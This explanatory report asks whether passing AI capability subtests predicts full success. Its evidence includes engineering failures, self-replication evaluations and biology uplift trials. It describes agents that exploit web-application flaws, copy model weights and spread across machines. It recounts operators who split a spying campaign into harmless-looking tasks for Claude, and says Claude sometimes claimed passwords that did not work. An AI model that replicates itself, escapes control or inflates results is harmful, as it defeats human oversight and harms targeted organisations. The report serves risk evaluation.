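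Research on professional competence is closer to the evaluator's problem. Medical schools often examine doctors at a series of stations, each with a short task such as questioning an actor who plays a patient. Rethans and colleagues (1991) tested Dutch general practitioners in an examination and also sent actors with the same complaints to see them during their everyday work, without telling the doctors which patients were actors. The doctors did better in the examination, and the correlation between their total scores in the two settings was close to zero. A moderate correlation appeared only when the researchers took into account how efficiently the doctors used their time.

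The doctors evidently knew how to do things that they skipped at work, where they had a waiting room full of patients. Everitt and colleagues found a similar gap in models, which measured blocks less carefully when the measuring was part of a larger task. In both cases, performance on the examination or subtask was better than performance in practice.

The examination can still be useful despite the near-zero correlation among doctors. All the participants were qualified, so their abilities differed much less than those of the general population, and noise can easily hide small differences in score. The same examination would probably separate doctors from people with no medical training. Component tests may work the same way for AI. They separated GPT-5.4 from the stronger models that completed The Last Ones, but could not clearly rank the two strongest.

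### Testing components and testing connections

Software engineers distinguish unit tests, which check a single component, from integration tests, which check that components work together. Suppose one part of an online shop calculates a price in pence and another part treats the number as pounds. Both parts can pass their unit tests, but the shop will still charge a hundred times too much. The fault is at the interface, where one component passes something to the next. Two spacecraft losses in the 1990s show what component tests can miss, and in both cases investigators published what the tests had covered.

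### Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA launched Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998 and lost contact with it on 23 September 1999, as it was entering orbit around Mars. The spacecraft controlled its orientation with spinning wheels and occasionally fired small thrusters to slow them down. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off its path. Ground software calculated the size of the push and wrote it to a file, which navigators used to work out the trajectory.

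According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the specification for this file required newton-seconds, a metric unit, but the ground software wrote the figures in pound-seconds. One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so a push of 10 newton-seconds appeared in the file as 2.25, and the navigation software treated it as 2.25 newton-seconds. The corresponding software on board the spacecraft used the correct units.

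Each error was small, but the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected, because engineers had dropped a planned daily turn that would have cancelled the build-up of spin. Nobody told the navigators. Over nine months, the errors added up and left the spacecraft about 170 kilometres too low. It was meant to pass 226 kilometres above Mars and could have survived at 80 kilometres, but it probably came within 57.

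NASA's investigators found that the developers had not properly used the file's specification when they wrote and tested the ground software. Nobody appeared to have tested the software end to end, and it was unclear whether anyone had checked it independently. Tom Gavin of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, quoted in NASA's *Lost In Translation* (2009), thought the problem was that nobody had checked the whole chain and caught the error, and he did not blame the person who made it.

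An end-to-end test, from a thruster firing to a predicted trajectory, could have exposed the error, but so could a component test that compared one figure in the file with the specification. The case supports testing what passes between components, which is less demanding than testing the whole mission.

The navigators also had chances to recover. They noticed odd data within about a week of starting to use the files in April 1999, but discussed it informally instead of reporting it through the project's problem-tracking system. Most of the thrust was at right angles to the line of sight from Earth, so they could see little of its effect in their tracking measurements. An hour before arrival, a new estimate put the closest approach as low as 110 kilometres. The team had discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise the path, but had not prepared for one and did not attempt it.

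### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after its launch sequence began. It carried two inertial reference systems, units that measure a rocket's orientation and movement. They had identical hardware and software, so that one could take over if the other failed, and their design was almost the same as on the older Ariane 4, where it had worked. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident step by step:

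1. A routine for aligning the units before lift-off kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. Ariane 4 had needed this in case of a late hold in the countdown, but Ariane 5 did not.
2. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so one value in the routine became much larger than its designers expected.
3. The software tried to convert this value to a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767, and the conversion failed.
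4. The backup unit shut down. The active unit did the same less than a tenth of a second later, for the same reason.
5. The main computer treated the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

Engineers had tested the units on their own, under environmental conditions harsher than they expected on Ariane 5. But nobody had checked how a unit would behave during Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. The project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the supplier had no trajectory requirement to test against.

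The project also ran many simulations of a complete flight. These included much of the real equipment, but software models replaced the two inertial units. Separate tests with a real unit checked little more than its electrical connections and basic communication. The engineers had planned to include the real units in the flight simulations but decided against it in 1992. Their reasons included that the units' own tests had already fully qualified them and that the artificial test signals would not be precise enough. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepted the arguments as technically valid but thought it risky to assume that tests of the unit alone, or its record on Ariane 4, had shown it was suitable for the new rocket.

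The software models had the same effect as a prepared state in a test of an AI agent. They supplied the rest of the rocket with clean navigation data that the real units would have stopped producing. A simulation could therefore show that the rocket would fly correctly if the units worked, but not whether the units would keep working during the flight.

Including the real units could have revealed the problem. The Board also concluded that a ground test of a single unit with simulated signals from Ariane 5's trajectory would have exposed it. The component tests were inadequate because they used the wrong conditions. Component tests of an AI agent could be inadequate for the same reason if they always start from tidy notes and a working login, even though the agent's own earlier steps would leave it without either.

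The rocket was carrying four Cluster science satellites worth more than $500 million. According to a trade-press report by Furniss, the manager of the Cluster project said that management had refused to approve a system test when it decided to reuse the Ariane 4 equipment. He had just lost his satellites, and the Board says instead that engineers decided against the test for technical reasons. Both accounts agree that the test did not take place. As a corrective measure, the European Space Agency planned to overlap its tests of equipment, rocket stages and the complete system, so that each level would recheck some of what the previous one had covered (ESA, 1996).

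These two cases show that components can pass their tests and still fail together, but not how often that happens. They are famous because they failed, and many other spacecraft have flown successfully after similar tests. The Board noted that reviews in a programme of this size catch thousands of problems.

### What failure-free component tests allow engineers to claim

Reliability theorists have worked out how much confidence component tests can justify in a whole system. In *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) had in mind software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. At two British power stations, testers could get the hardware for only one component of the protection system, so they could not run large numbers of tests on the whole system.

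If a complete system passes N tests without a failure, then at 95% confidence:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ N

After 3,000 successful tests, the system should fail no more than about once in 1,000 demands. The 3 is a rounded value of ln(1/0.05).

To use component tests instead, an engineer lists the smallest sets of components that would make the system fail if they all failed together. If every component is necessary, each one is such a set by itself. If the system works as long as any two of three components work, each pair is a set. The engineer then adds up the tests of the components in each set and uses the smallest total in place of N.

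This works because a long row of successes limits how often the components can fail. If component i has a failure rate qᵢ and passes nᵢ tests, then the rates compatible with the results roughly satisfy:

q₁n₁ + q₂n₂ + … + qₘnₘ ≤ 3

In the worst case, all the failures occur in the least-tested set, and its components always fail together. Bishop and Povyakalo don't need to assume that components fail independently, because they allow for this worst case. For 3,000 tests in total and three components with different software, the limits are:

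| What the system needs | Tests per component | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All three components | 1,000 each | 0.3% |
| Any two of the three | 1,000 each | 0.15% |
| Any two of the three | 100, 100 and 2,800 | 1.5% |
| Any one of the three | Any split | 0.1% |

The third row shows how much a few neglected components can weaken a claim. But an even split of tests isn't always best, because for some systems, running all the tests on one critical component justifies the strongest claim. *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2022) describes a way to find the best split for any system.

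For the intrusion, where every step is necessary on a single fixed route, the theory implies that an agent that passed 50 tests in a row on each of the six steps would fail the whole at most about 3 ÷ 50, or 6%, of the time. Fifty successful runs of the complete intrusion would justify the same claim. If the theory applied to AI agents, component tests could therefore demonstrate end-to-end ability without assuming that the steps are independent.

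It rests on other assumptions, however:

- The system never fails while all its components are working.
- The tests include the situations that arise in real use, in realistic proportions.
- The tests detect every failure.
- The result of one test doesn't affect the cause of failure in another.

The integration view is about failures between steps, which the first assumption rules out. An agent can find a flaw, exploit it, and then forget which machine it controls, so it fails the whole task without failing any listed step. Evaluators could add each transition between steps to the list of components, but they would then need to test the transitions as often as the steps.

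The second assumption failed for Ariane 5 because no test of the inertial unit included the new trajectory. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2017) offers a correction for when tests and real use contain different mixes of situations. Reweighting the test results in this way could not have helped Ariane 5, because there were no results from the new trajectory to reweight.

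Reactor protection software is also easier to test than an agent because operators normally reset it after each shutdown. It therefore starts every demand from the same state, which testers can reproduce exactly. In a continuous run, an agent starts step 5 from whatever state it reached in steps 1 to 4.

The theory is much less useful for arguing that an agent is incapable. If the agent must pass every milestone to cause harm, the relevant set contains all the milestones, and the evaluator can add their tests together. But as Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out, failures on separate milestones justify no stronger claim than the same number of failures on the whole task, unless the evaluator has good reason to multiply the milestone probabilities.

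### What carries over to AI agents

Evaluators could borrow the idea of overlapping tests. For the six-step intrusion, they could test steps 1 and 2 together, then 2 and 3, and so on. Five tests would cover every transition between neighbouring steps and use fewer resources than repeated runs of the whole intrusion. They would still miss dependencies between steps that are further apart, such as a password that the agent finds in step 1 and doesn't need until step 5.

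Evaluators could also inspect what the agent passes from one step to the next, as NASA's developers should have done with the thruster file. They might see that the agent's notes omit a version number or list a guess as a fact before the error causes a failure. The research on training gives another reason to test simultaneous demands together, particularly attacking and staying hidden, because practicing parts separately prepares people worst for doing them at the same time.

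The engineering analogy is weaker when an agent can choose its own route. Engineers know which components a rocket has and what each should pass to the next, because they designed it. Nobody has written such a specification for an agent's intrusion, and the agent may skip a step that the evaluator thought was necessary.

An agent may also repair a bad handover between steps. The navigation software could not detect that a figure was 4.45 times too small, and Ariane 5's computer could not check whether a sudden change of direction was plausible. Software-engineering agents, by contrast, sometimes recover after an error message exposes a mistake. The spacecraft cases may therefore exaggerate how often one bad handover would ruin an agent's whole run.

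When it is unclear whether parts will work together, a cautious engineer and a cautious evaluator have to make opposite assumptions. The engineer should assume that two working components won't connect, because the danger is that the system fails. An evaluator of dangerous capabilities is worried that the agent will succeed, so the safer assumption is that the agent can combine the steps it has passed.

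## Whether passing the subtasks of self-replication has meant full replication

An AI system replicates itself when it sets up a working copy of itself on another computer. Researchers tested the component tasks separately for several years before anyone tested much of the process in a single run, so the early component results can now be compared with those of later, longer tests.

### Twelve tasks in 2023

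Kinniment and colleagues studied a broader ability, which they called autonomous replication and adaptation. A system has it to the extent that it can do all of the following without help:

- make money, for example through freelance work or crime;
- use money or other resources to get more computing power;
- install its own weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and supporting software on new machines, and improve itself;
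- notice when a strategy is failing and try another.

The last item is an integration skill, so a system could pass tests of the other three and still fall short.

The researchers made their twelve tasks easier than replicating and adapting in the real world. They were fairly confident that a system able to do that would complete most or all of the tasks, so repeated failure was evidence that a system could not. Four agents each tried every task and succeeded in 9 of the 48 attempts. No agent completed any of the eight hardest tasks, which included those closest to an agent copying itself: setting up a language model on a rented server, writing a program that turns a language model into an agent, and making an agent restart automatically. In one attempt at the restart task, the agent issued a command that would have shut it down if it had been running on that machine.

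Some failures happened between steps. Three of the agents could delegate work to new copies of themselves. The copies couldn't see what the original had done, and the original often left out details they needed, such as account credentials. In the deceptive email task, one agent didn't mention the target's university when it delegated the research. It ended up researching a different person with the same name and basing its message on that person.

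Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from able to replicate and adapt. But they would not extend this conclusion to the next generation of models, such as one with 100 times the effective computing power, unless evaluators also tested the new model during training. Better supporting software or further training might also make the existing models much more capable. The released version of GPT-4 had already completed a few more tasks than an earlier version, even though the aim of its extra training was helpfulness and harmlessness, not replication.

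### What counts as full replication

Later claims about self-replication are hard to compare because researchers have defined it differently. Kinniment and colleagues didn't require a system to steal its own weights from its developer, since a person might leak or steal them first. *RepliBench*, the AI Security Institute's set of component tests, includes taking the weights as one of four domains of replication, along with obtaining resources, deploying a copy onto new computers, and persisting there.

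A strict definition would require all four in one continuous run, plus a copy that can do the same again. The system would have to:

1. obtain computing power that nobody had set aside for it;
2. obtain its own weights;
3. get a working copy running;
4. keep the copy running when people try to remove it;
5. produce a copy that can repeat the whole process.

Without the fourth requirement, a copy that a company deleted within a day could count as a replication. The fifth rules out a process that stops after one generation. An open-weight model already meets the second, because anyone, including the model itself, can download its weights.

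### Fifteen families out of twenty

The *RepliBench* paper, published in April 2025, sorts 86 tasks into 20 families. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested, scored above 50% on 15 families, but on only nine when the evaluators used the hardest version of each. These scores are pass@10, the chance of at least one success in ten tries.

That is a generous way to score a component. If the tries are independent, a model with a 6.7% chance of success on each try has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Suppose replication requires four tasks, one from each domain, and a model only just reaches that 50% on each. Its chance of completing all four is about 6% with ten tries at each task, but about 1 in 50,000 with one try at each.

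The AI Security Institute found that the models were consistently good at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating the websites of companies that rent it out, but much weaker at deploying copies and keeping access to the machines. One of the harder tasks, "Recursive Replication", required an agent to spread copies of itself across a network and then tested whether a copy could do the same. The Institute cautioned that not even success on every task "guarantees end-to-end replication capability".

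Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that success on the Institute's replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The Institute still thought models "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", partly because they had trouble getting and keeping access to new computers. Models had earlier done well on tests of obtaining computing power, but using a rental company's website is only part of getting a machine. In the Institute's earlier tests, models had failed completely at faking the identity checks that banks use.

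A model can also average 60% while failing completely at a necessary part of replication, for example by scoring 80% in three domains and zero in the fourth.

### Copies on a machine that was already open

While the Institute was reporting partial success, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai claimed in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (December 2024) that two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, could already replicate themselves. Many people regard self-replication as a warning sign of losing control over AI.

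The researchers gave each model tools for operating a computer and told it to replicate. According to Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself*, one model produced a separate, working copy in 50% of ten trials and the other in 90%. When files were missing or programs conflicted, the agents often shut down the conflicting programs, restarted the machine or searched it for useful information. The two models were weaker than the leading ones, but they could still recover from some errors on this task.

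A second Fudan study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), found that 11 of 32 AI systems could self-replicate. The researchers contrasted this result with the conclusions of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had judged that o3-mini and Gemini posed minimal risk of self-replication. The researchers said they had followed the same evaluation protocol as the companies.

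The two conclusions conflict less than they appear to. In the second study, the agent already had direct access to the machine where the copy would run, so its success showed that a model could install and start itself when someone else had supplied the computer, which is the third requirement in the strict definition. A developer judging the risk that a model will spread across the internet also has to consider how the model would get a computer, as Google DeepMind did when it included setting up a digital wallet among its self-proliferation tasks.

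The Fudan results still rule out the safety argument that current models can't replicate because they can't install and run a copy of themselves. A developer who claims that a model can't replicate has to point to some other step in the pathway, and for open-weight models that step can't be obtaining the weights.

### Breaking in and copying in one run

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety group Palisade Research, tested the next step, in which the agent had to gain control of the computer on its own.

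Most runs used two isolated, simulated machines. The agent worked from the first, which held a model's weights and the software to run that model as an agent. The second ran a web application with one planted flaw. A single prompt told the agent to break into the second machine, find login details there and install a full copy of the weights and software. Nobody helped the agent after that. The run succeeded if the copy answered requests.

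The researchers built four applications, each with a different class of flaw: hash bypass, server-side template injection, SQL injection and broken access control. In the two injection flaws, the application treats part of a visitor's input as instructions. The other two let a visitor past a check that should have stopped them. All four classes are common in real software, but these examples were easy and had no defences.

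The open-weight models, all from Alibaba's Qwen family, copied their own weights. Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers and couldn't access their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen3.5-122B instead. Excluding runs in which the model refused the task, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working copy in 81% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 33%. Excluding refusals makes sense in a test of ability, but GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82 times, so its 33% comes from only 36 runs.

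The success rates for breaking in and for the whole task were often very different:

| Model | Gained full control of the target | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 33% |

The three Claude models would have scored equally on a component test of breaking in. GPT-5 would also have passed it easily, since it logged in to the target in 45 of 47 runs, but it never produced a working copy.

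These results also give some idea of how the Institute's component scores related to full replication. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, a month before the Institute reported success rates of over 60% on its component tests. The two models produced working copies in 16% and 0% of runs, respectively, even though the runs skipped much of the pathway. Three months later, Opus 4.6 reached 81%. The comparison is rough because the tests and agent software were different, but a developer who was reassured by the gap in November would have had little time to prepare.

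### Where the copying failed

Air and colleagues recorded eight milestones in each run, and the main obstacle came later in the run with each new Claude model. Opus 4 took control of the target in all 36 runs but copied the weights across in only eight. Opus 4.5 copied them in 32 of 37 runs and launched the copied model in 26, but only six of those copies answered requests. Opus 4.6 launched 34 copies, of which 29 answered.

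Transferring a very large file and getting a model to run are individual steps, so failing at them doesn't show that the Claude models had trouble combining steps. A component test of installing a model on an unfamiliar server might have predicted these failures.

The Qwen models provide better evidence of failures between steps. They could hold less text in context, so the agent that broke in had to launch a second agent, give it the login details and have it do the copying. Qwen3.5-122B took control of the target in 30 runs but got the second agent started in only 15. The second agent finished the job in nine of those 15. Handing over work had also been a weak point three years earlier, when Kinniment and colleagues' agents forgot to pass on credentials.

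Two models that used the same agent software and the same type of processor also differed at the handover. Qwen3.6-35B was better at breaking in than Qwen3.6-27B, but it started the second agent in only 10 of the 25 runs where it could have, compared with 27 of 28 for the smaller model, a difference too large to be chance. The smaller model also ended up with more working copies, though that difference could be chance.

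Air and colleagues attribute most failures after the handover to the agent filling its context window or the file transfer timing out, "rather than capability limits". If they are right, a longer time limit or better software would raise the success rates without any change to the model. But an agent that fills its context window with unnecessary output has managed a limited resource badly, and a real operation would have limits too.

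The agents also found ways around some steps. On the second application, 94% of runs gained full control of the machine but only 79% logged in to it, because the flaw let agents run commands without logging in. In some runs, agents chose to download the model from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, instead of copying it from the first machine as the researchers had expected. Opus 4.6 did this most often. Replication therefore didn't require logging in or copying the weights between machines, although both looked necessary in the researchers' list of milestones.

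### The parts this test left out

The experiment ran breaking in, copying and starting a model as one task, but it covered the four *RepliBench* domains unevenly:

| Domain | Qwen models | Claude and GPT models |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Broke into a named machine with one easy flaw and a suitable processor | The same |
| Getting the weights out | Copied their own weights, which were unprotected | Copied Qwen's weights, which were unprotected |
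| Deploying onto new computers | Had to get the copy to answer requests | The same |
| Persisting there | No test of surviving removal | No test of surviving removal |

The prompt named the target, so agents didn't have to search the internet for a machine. Air and colleagues think finding powerful servers that are both reachable and easy to break into is probably the main obstacle to real-world replication. Their targets also stored login details where the application could reveal them. Real applications rarely do this, so an attacker would usually have to do more work to get from the application to the machine underneath.

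Breaking in did remove one obstacle from the Institute's tests. A model that can't pass an identity check can't easily rent a server in its own name, but it doesn't need to if it can take over someone else's. The result is therefore evidence that a model can get around a subtask it fails by using another route, at least when the target is weak.

For the Claude and GPT models, the word "self-replication" is misleading. Opus 4.6 installed Qwen, but it did not show that it could obtain its own weights from Anthropic or find enough hardware to run them. Air and colleagues used the closed models to estimate what open-weight models might soon do. The result would bear more directly on closed models if one of them would run a smaller model as its successor, since that would not require stealing weights and would need less hardware. Whether that counts as replication depends on whether the concern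 is the survival of one model or the spread of agents working towards the same goal.

Outside experts mostly objected to the weak targets. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared the test environments to "soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He also thought sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would reveal the intrusion. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* similarly considered it infeasible for a model as powerful as Claude Mythos to replicate, because of the resources it would need.

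The objection about file size is strong for an ordinary office network but weaker for the machines a replicating model would need, because companies that own powerful AI processors routinely move large models between them. Agents in the experiment also used several methods of transfer, so a defender couldn't look for just one. Smaller models reduce the problem further. Qwen3.6-27B needs only a single processor, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour, and it matched GPT-5.4's 33% success rate.

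The objection about weak targets is harder to answer from this experiment. GPT-6.2 Astra later succeeded on the Zero Energy range, which shows that some models can now take over a much better protected network. But that was a different model in a different test, so combining the two results would again mean inferring the whole from its parts.

### From one copy to a chain

A copy is more dangerous if it can make further copies. To test whether copies could do this, Air and colleagues saved the state of machines that Qwen3.5-122B had taken over, then started attacks on new targets from those saved states. The first attack had succeeded in 19% of runs, the second succeeded in 9% and the third in 6%. The targets had different flaws, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean that the copies were worse than the original.

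Multiplying the three rates gives about a 1 in 900 chance of completing the chain with one attempt at each stage. The researchers also ran a chain without saved states. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada with a single prompt, and it spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, using a different flaw each time. The prompt included nothing about the later targets, although the researchers had set up each machine so that it could find the next one under the same name.

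The one run described shows that a complete chain is possible but not how often it would succeed. If the model had an independent 33% chance of passing each stage, it would complete all three about 4% of the time.

A chain doesn't need to be reliable for the number of copies to grow. If a copy makes a attempts before someone removes it, and each attempt succeeds with probability s, the population tends to grow when:

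a × s > 1

At a 6% success rate, a copy needs 17 attempts to leave more than one successor on average. Each replication in the experiment took 30 to 60 minutes, so 17 attempts of that length would take 8.5 to 17 hours. A developer would therefore be wrong to dismiss a 6% success rate as unreliable if copies could survive for a day and find enough weak targets. The experiment provides the least evidence for these two parts of the pathway.

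### Small models on household devices

In October 2026, Anthropic published a study of replication on much cheaper hardware, such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. Such devices far outnumber AI servers and are often poorly protected. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that the researchers got 15 TV boxes to run a relatively large model together, though slowly.

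Here too, models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up their weights) could do many of the necessary steps but struggled to complete the sequence, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that one model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. But GLM-5.2, a much larger model, was the only open-weight model tested that completed the end-to-end evaluation, and that evaluation was simplified, with some security steps removed.

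Copies could also improve by learning from earlier ones. When instances of the small Qwen3.5-9B read notes from earlier copies, their success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation, Digital Trends reports. A calculation that gives every copy the same chance of success would leave out this improvement. The models wrote the notes without human help, and the notes helped them combine subtasks in ways they couldn't on their own.

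Anthropic predicted that small models would reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, and that small models able to spread their own weights might follow soon after. The prediction extrapolates from simplified tests, so it provides little evidence about when such a model could get past the security steps that the researchers removed.

Reaching that level might not affect whether a developer releases a model. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic's safety policy originally listed autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but that Anthropic reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024 and removed it as a trigger in 2026. OpenAI also moved it to a research category that doesn't delay releases. People can already download the small models in Anthropic's study, and no developer can take those copies back.

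## Whether people can supply the integration that an AI lacks

In the replication experiments, an agent that briefed its successor badly or filled its context window could fail the whole run, because nobody helped after the first prompt. A person watching could have corrected the briefing in a minute. A model that is poor at joining steps may still be dangerous if a skilled person joins them for it.

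The consultancy Booz Allen argues that a model that can do parts of a computer intrusion already reduces the time and expertise that people need. Only one of the 18 models it tested could carry out a full intrusion, but it does not regard that ability as the threshold for danger. AI systems have been able to do some of the parts for a while. In August 2025, they found 54 of 63 planted flaws in the final of a competition held by the American defence research agency DARPA, according to TechInformed. A person can also divide the work among several models, so no single model has to be able to do all of it.

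But people make mistakes of their own. The earlier formula for the intrusion, with a chance p for each step and j for each join, can allow for this by adding u, the chance that the person gets the AI's help and uses it correctly:

probability of the whole = (p × u)⁶ × j⁵

Suppose p is 90% throughout, and try some invented values for the rest:

| Who joins the steps | u | j | Chance of completing the whole |
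|---|---|---|---|
| The AI, with no person involved | 100% | 50% | 1.7% |
| An experienced operator | 100% | 95% | 41% |
| A novice | 70% | 80% | 2.0% |

The novice is much better than the AI at joining steps, but loses nearly all of that advantage by misusing the AI's help. The operator's 41% may be too low, since an expert can also spot a bad answer and ask again.

### Operators who approved each stage

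In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that skilled operators had used Claude Code, its software for coding agents, to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic had discovered the campaign in September and attributed it to a group backed by the Chinese state.

The operators chose the targets and built software that broke each attack into small technical tasks, gave them to separate instances of Claude and tracked the results. They told Claude it was doing defensive tests for a legitimate security company, and many of the tasks looked harmless in isolation. People approved the main transitions, such as going from surveying a network to attacking it, starting to use stolen passwords, and deciding which data to take. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points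 per campaign.

Those points mostly came between steps, so people could have done a tenth of the work and still made most of the decisions that connected the steps of an attack. The division of labor wasn't strict, though, because the software handled some of the transitions automatically and Claude made many smaller decisions within each stage.

The operators also had to check what Claude told them. It sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, and Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A novice, unlike an experienced intruder, might plan around a password before trying it.

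Security researchers criticised Anthropic for not publishing any of the technical traces that would let others confirm the attacks or look for them in their own networks. Some doubted that attackers could get such dependable work from a model that often frustrated ordinary users. Anthropic's first account also said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic had to correct to thousands of requests, often several per second.

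The 80–90% figure is Anthropic's own estimate, and outsiders can't check how it measured the work. If the true share was lower, people did more of the attack than Anthropic thought, and the case is weaker evidence for the importance of AI relative to human operators. The group got into only a few of its targets, mostly with tools that anyone can obtain. Nobody knows how many it would have breached without Claude, so the campaign can't be used to measure uplift.

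### Novices who did worse than the AI they were using

Uplift studies have a comparison group. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices hard questions and computer-based tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices could use several leading models from the first half of 2025, while others had only the internet.

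AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase of roughly three and a half times. The paper's description of them as 4.16 times more accurate treats a ratio of odds as a ratio of accuracies. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions about laboratory work, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without. Experts who could use the internet but not AI scored 22%.

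Yet the models often did better alone. On a similar test of molecular biology, AI alone scored 49%, while novices using AI scored 25%, below the experts' 33%. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported in May 2026 that the latest models alone scored 55–61% on the virology test. The comparison with the novices' 28% is not quite fair because the novices used older models, but AI also did better alone on the molecular biology test.

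Most participants tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when different models disagreed. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the AI tended to do better. When the AI is usually right on a test and users can't tell when it is wrong, those who overrule it will lose marks, but deference would hurt their performance on a task where the AI is usually wrong.

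The one clear exception was a very difficult general test called Humanity's Last Exam, on which novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. The novices may have improved the AI's answers by questioning and refining them. But a few participants found questions from this test online, so the result is poor evidence that novices improve on a model's work.

The study also had few participants. Ten people without a science background took the written and multiple-choice tests, and 47 with technical backgrounds did the longer computer tasks.

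### The same generation of models in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of novices' practical work by Active Site, a non-profit research organisation. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 77 of them could use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. The AI developers' extra safety filters were off, so the trial measured how much the models could help with fewer restrictions.

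The participants worked on five tasks that together represented the main skills needed to produce a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

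Four people with AI finished (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). A difference of one person is no evidence that AI made things worse, and because so few people finished, it is only weak evidence that AI made no difference. The ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62.

Hong and colleagues designed their trial expecting success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting one that tripled them.

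The results for separate tasks were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group succeeded, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI would multiply the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison. The interval includes effects from a 26% drop in the chance of success to more than a doubling, but not the roughly threefold gains in the written study.

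A modest gain at each step could become large over a sequence. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of three independent tasks, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.9. But the statistical model's estimate of the multiplier for the core sequence was only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, so the gains didn't appear to compound. One possible reason is that the few people who could finish everything were talented enough to do so without AI.

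Completing the core sequence did not amount to end-to-end success either, because Hong and colleagues never required participants to join the tasks into one workflow. For the last core task, participants received DNA the researchers had prepared instead of using their own. They also had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain restricted materials. The 5.2% and 6.6% are therefore the shares of people who passed three component tests, and fewer would probably have completed the same work in one continuous project.

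### Why the written scores were a poor guide

In an article for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, one of the trial's authors, notes that before the trial, OpenAI's o3, one of the models used in it, had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. The trial's result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk.

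By the time a troubleshooting question appears in a test, someone has already noticed that an experiment went wrong, picked out the relevant details and described them in technical language. Novices in a laboratory have to do all this before they can ask a useful question. A high score therefore shows what the AI can do once this work has been done.

Participants in the written study could give a model the question exactly as written, while those in the laboratory had to write their own questions. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. People who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a physical technique by watching someone do it.

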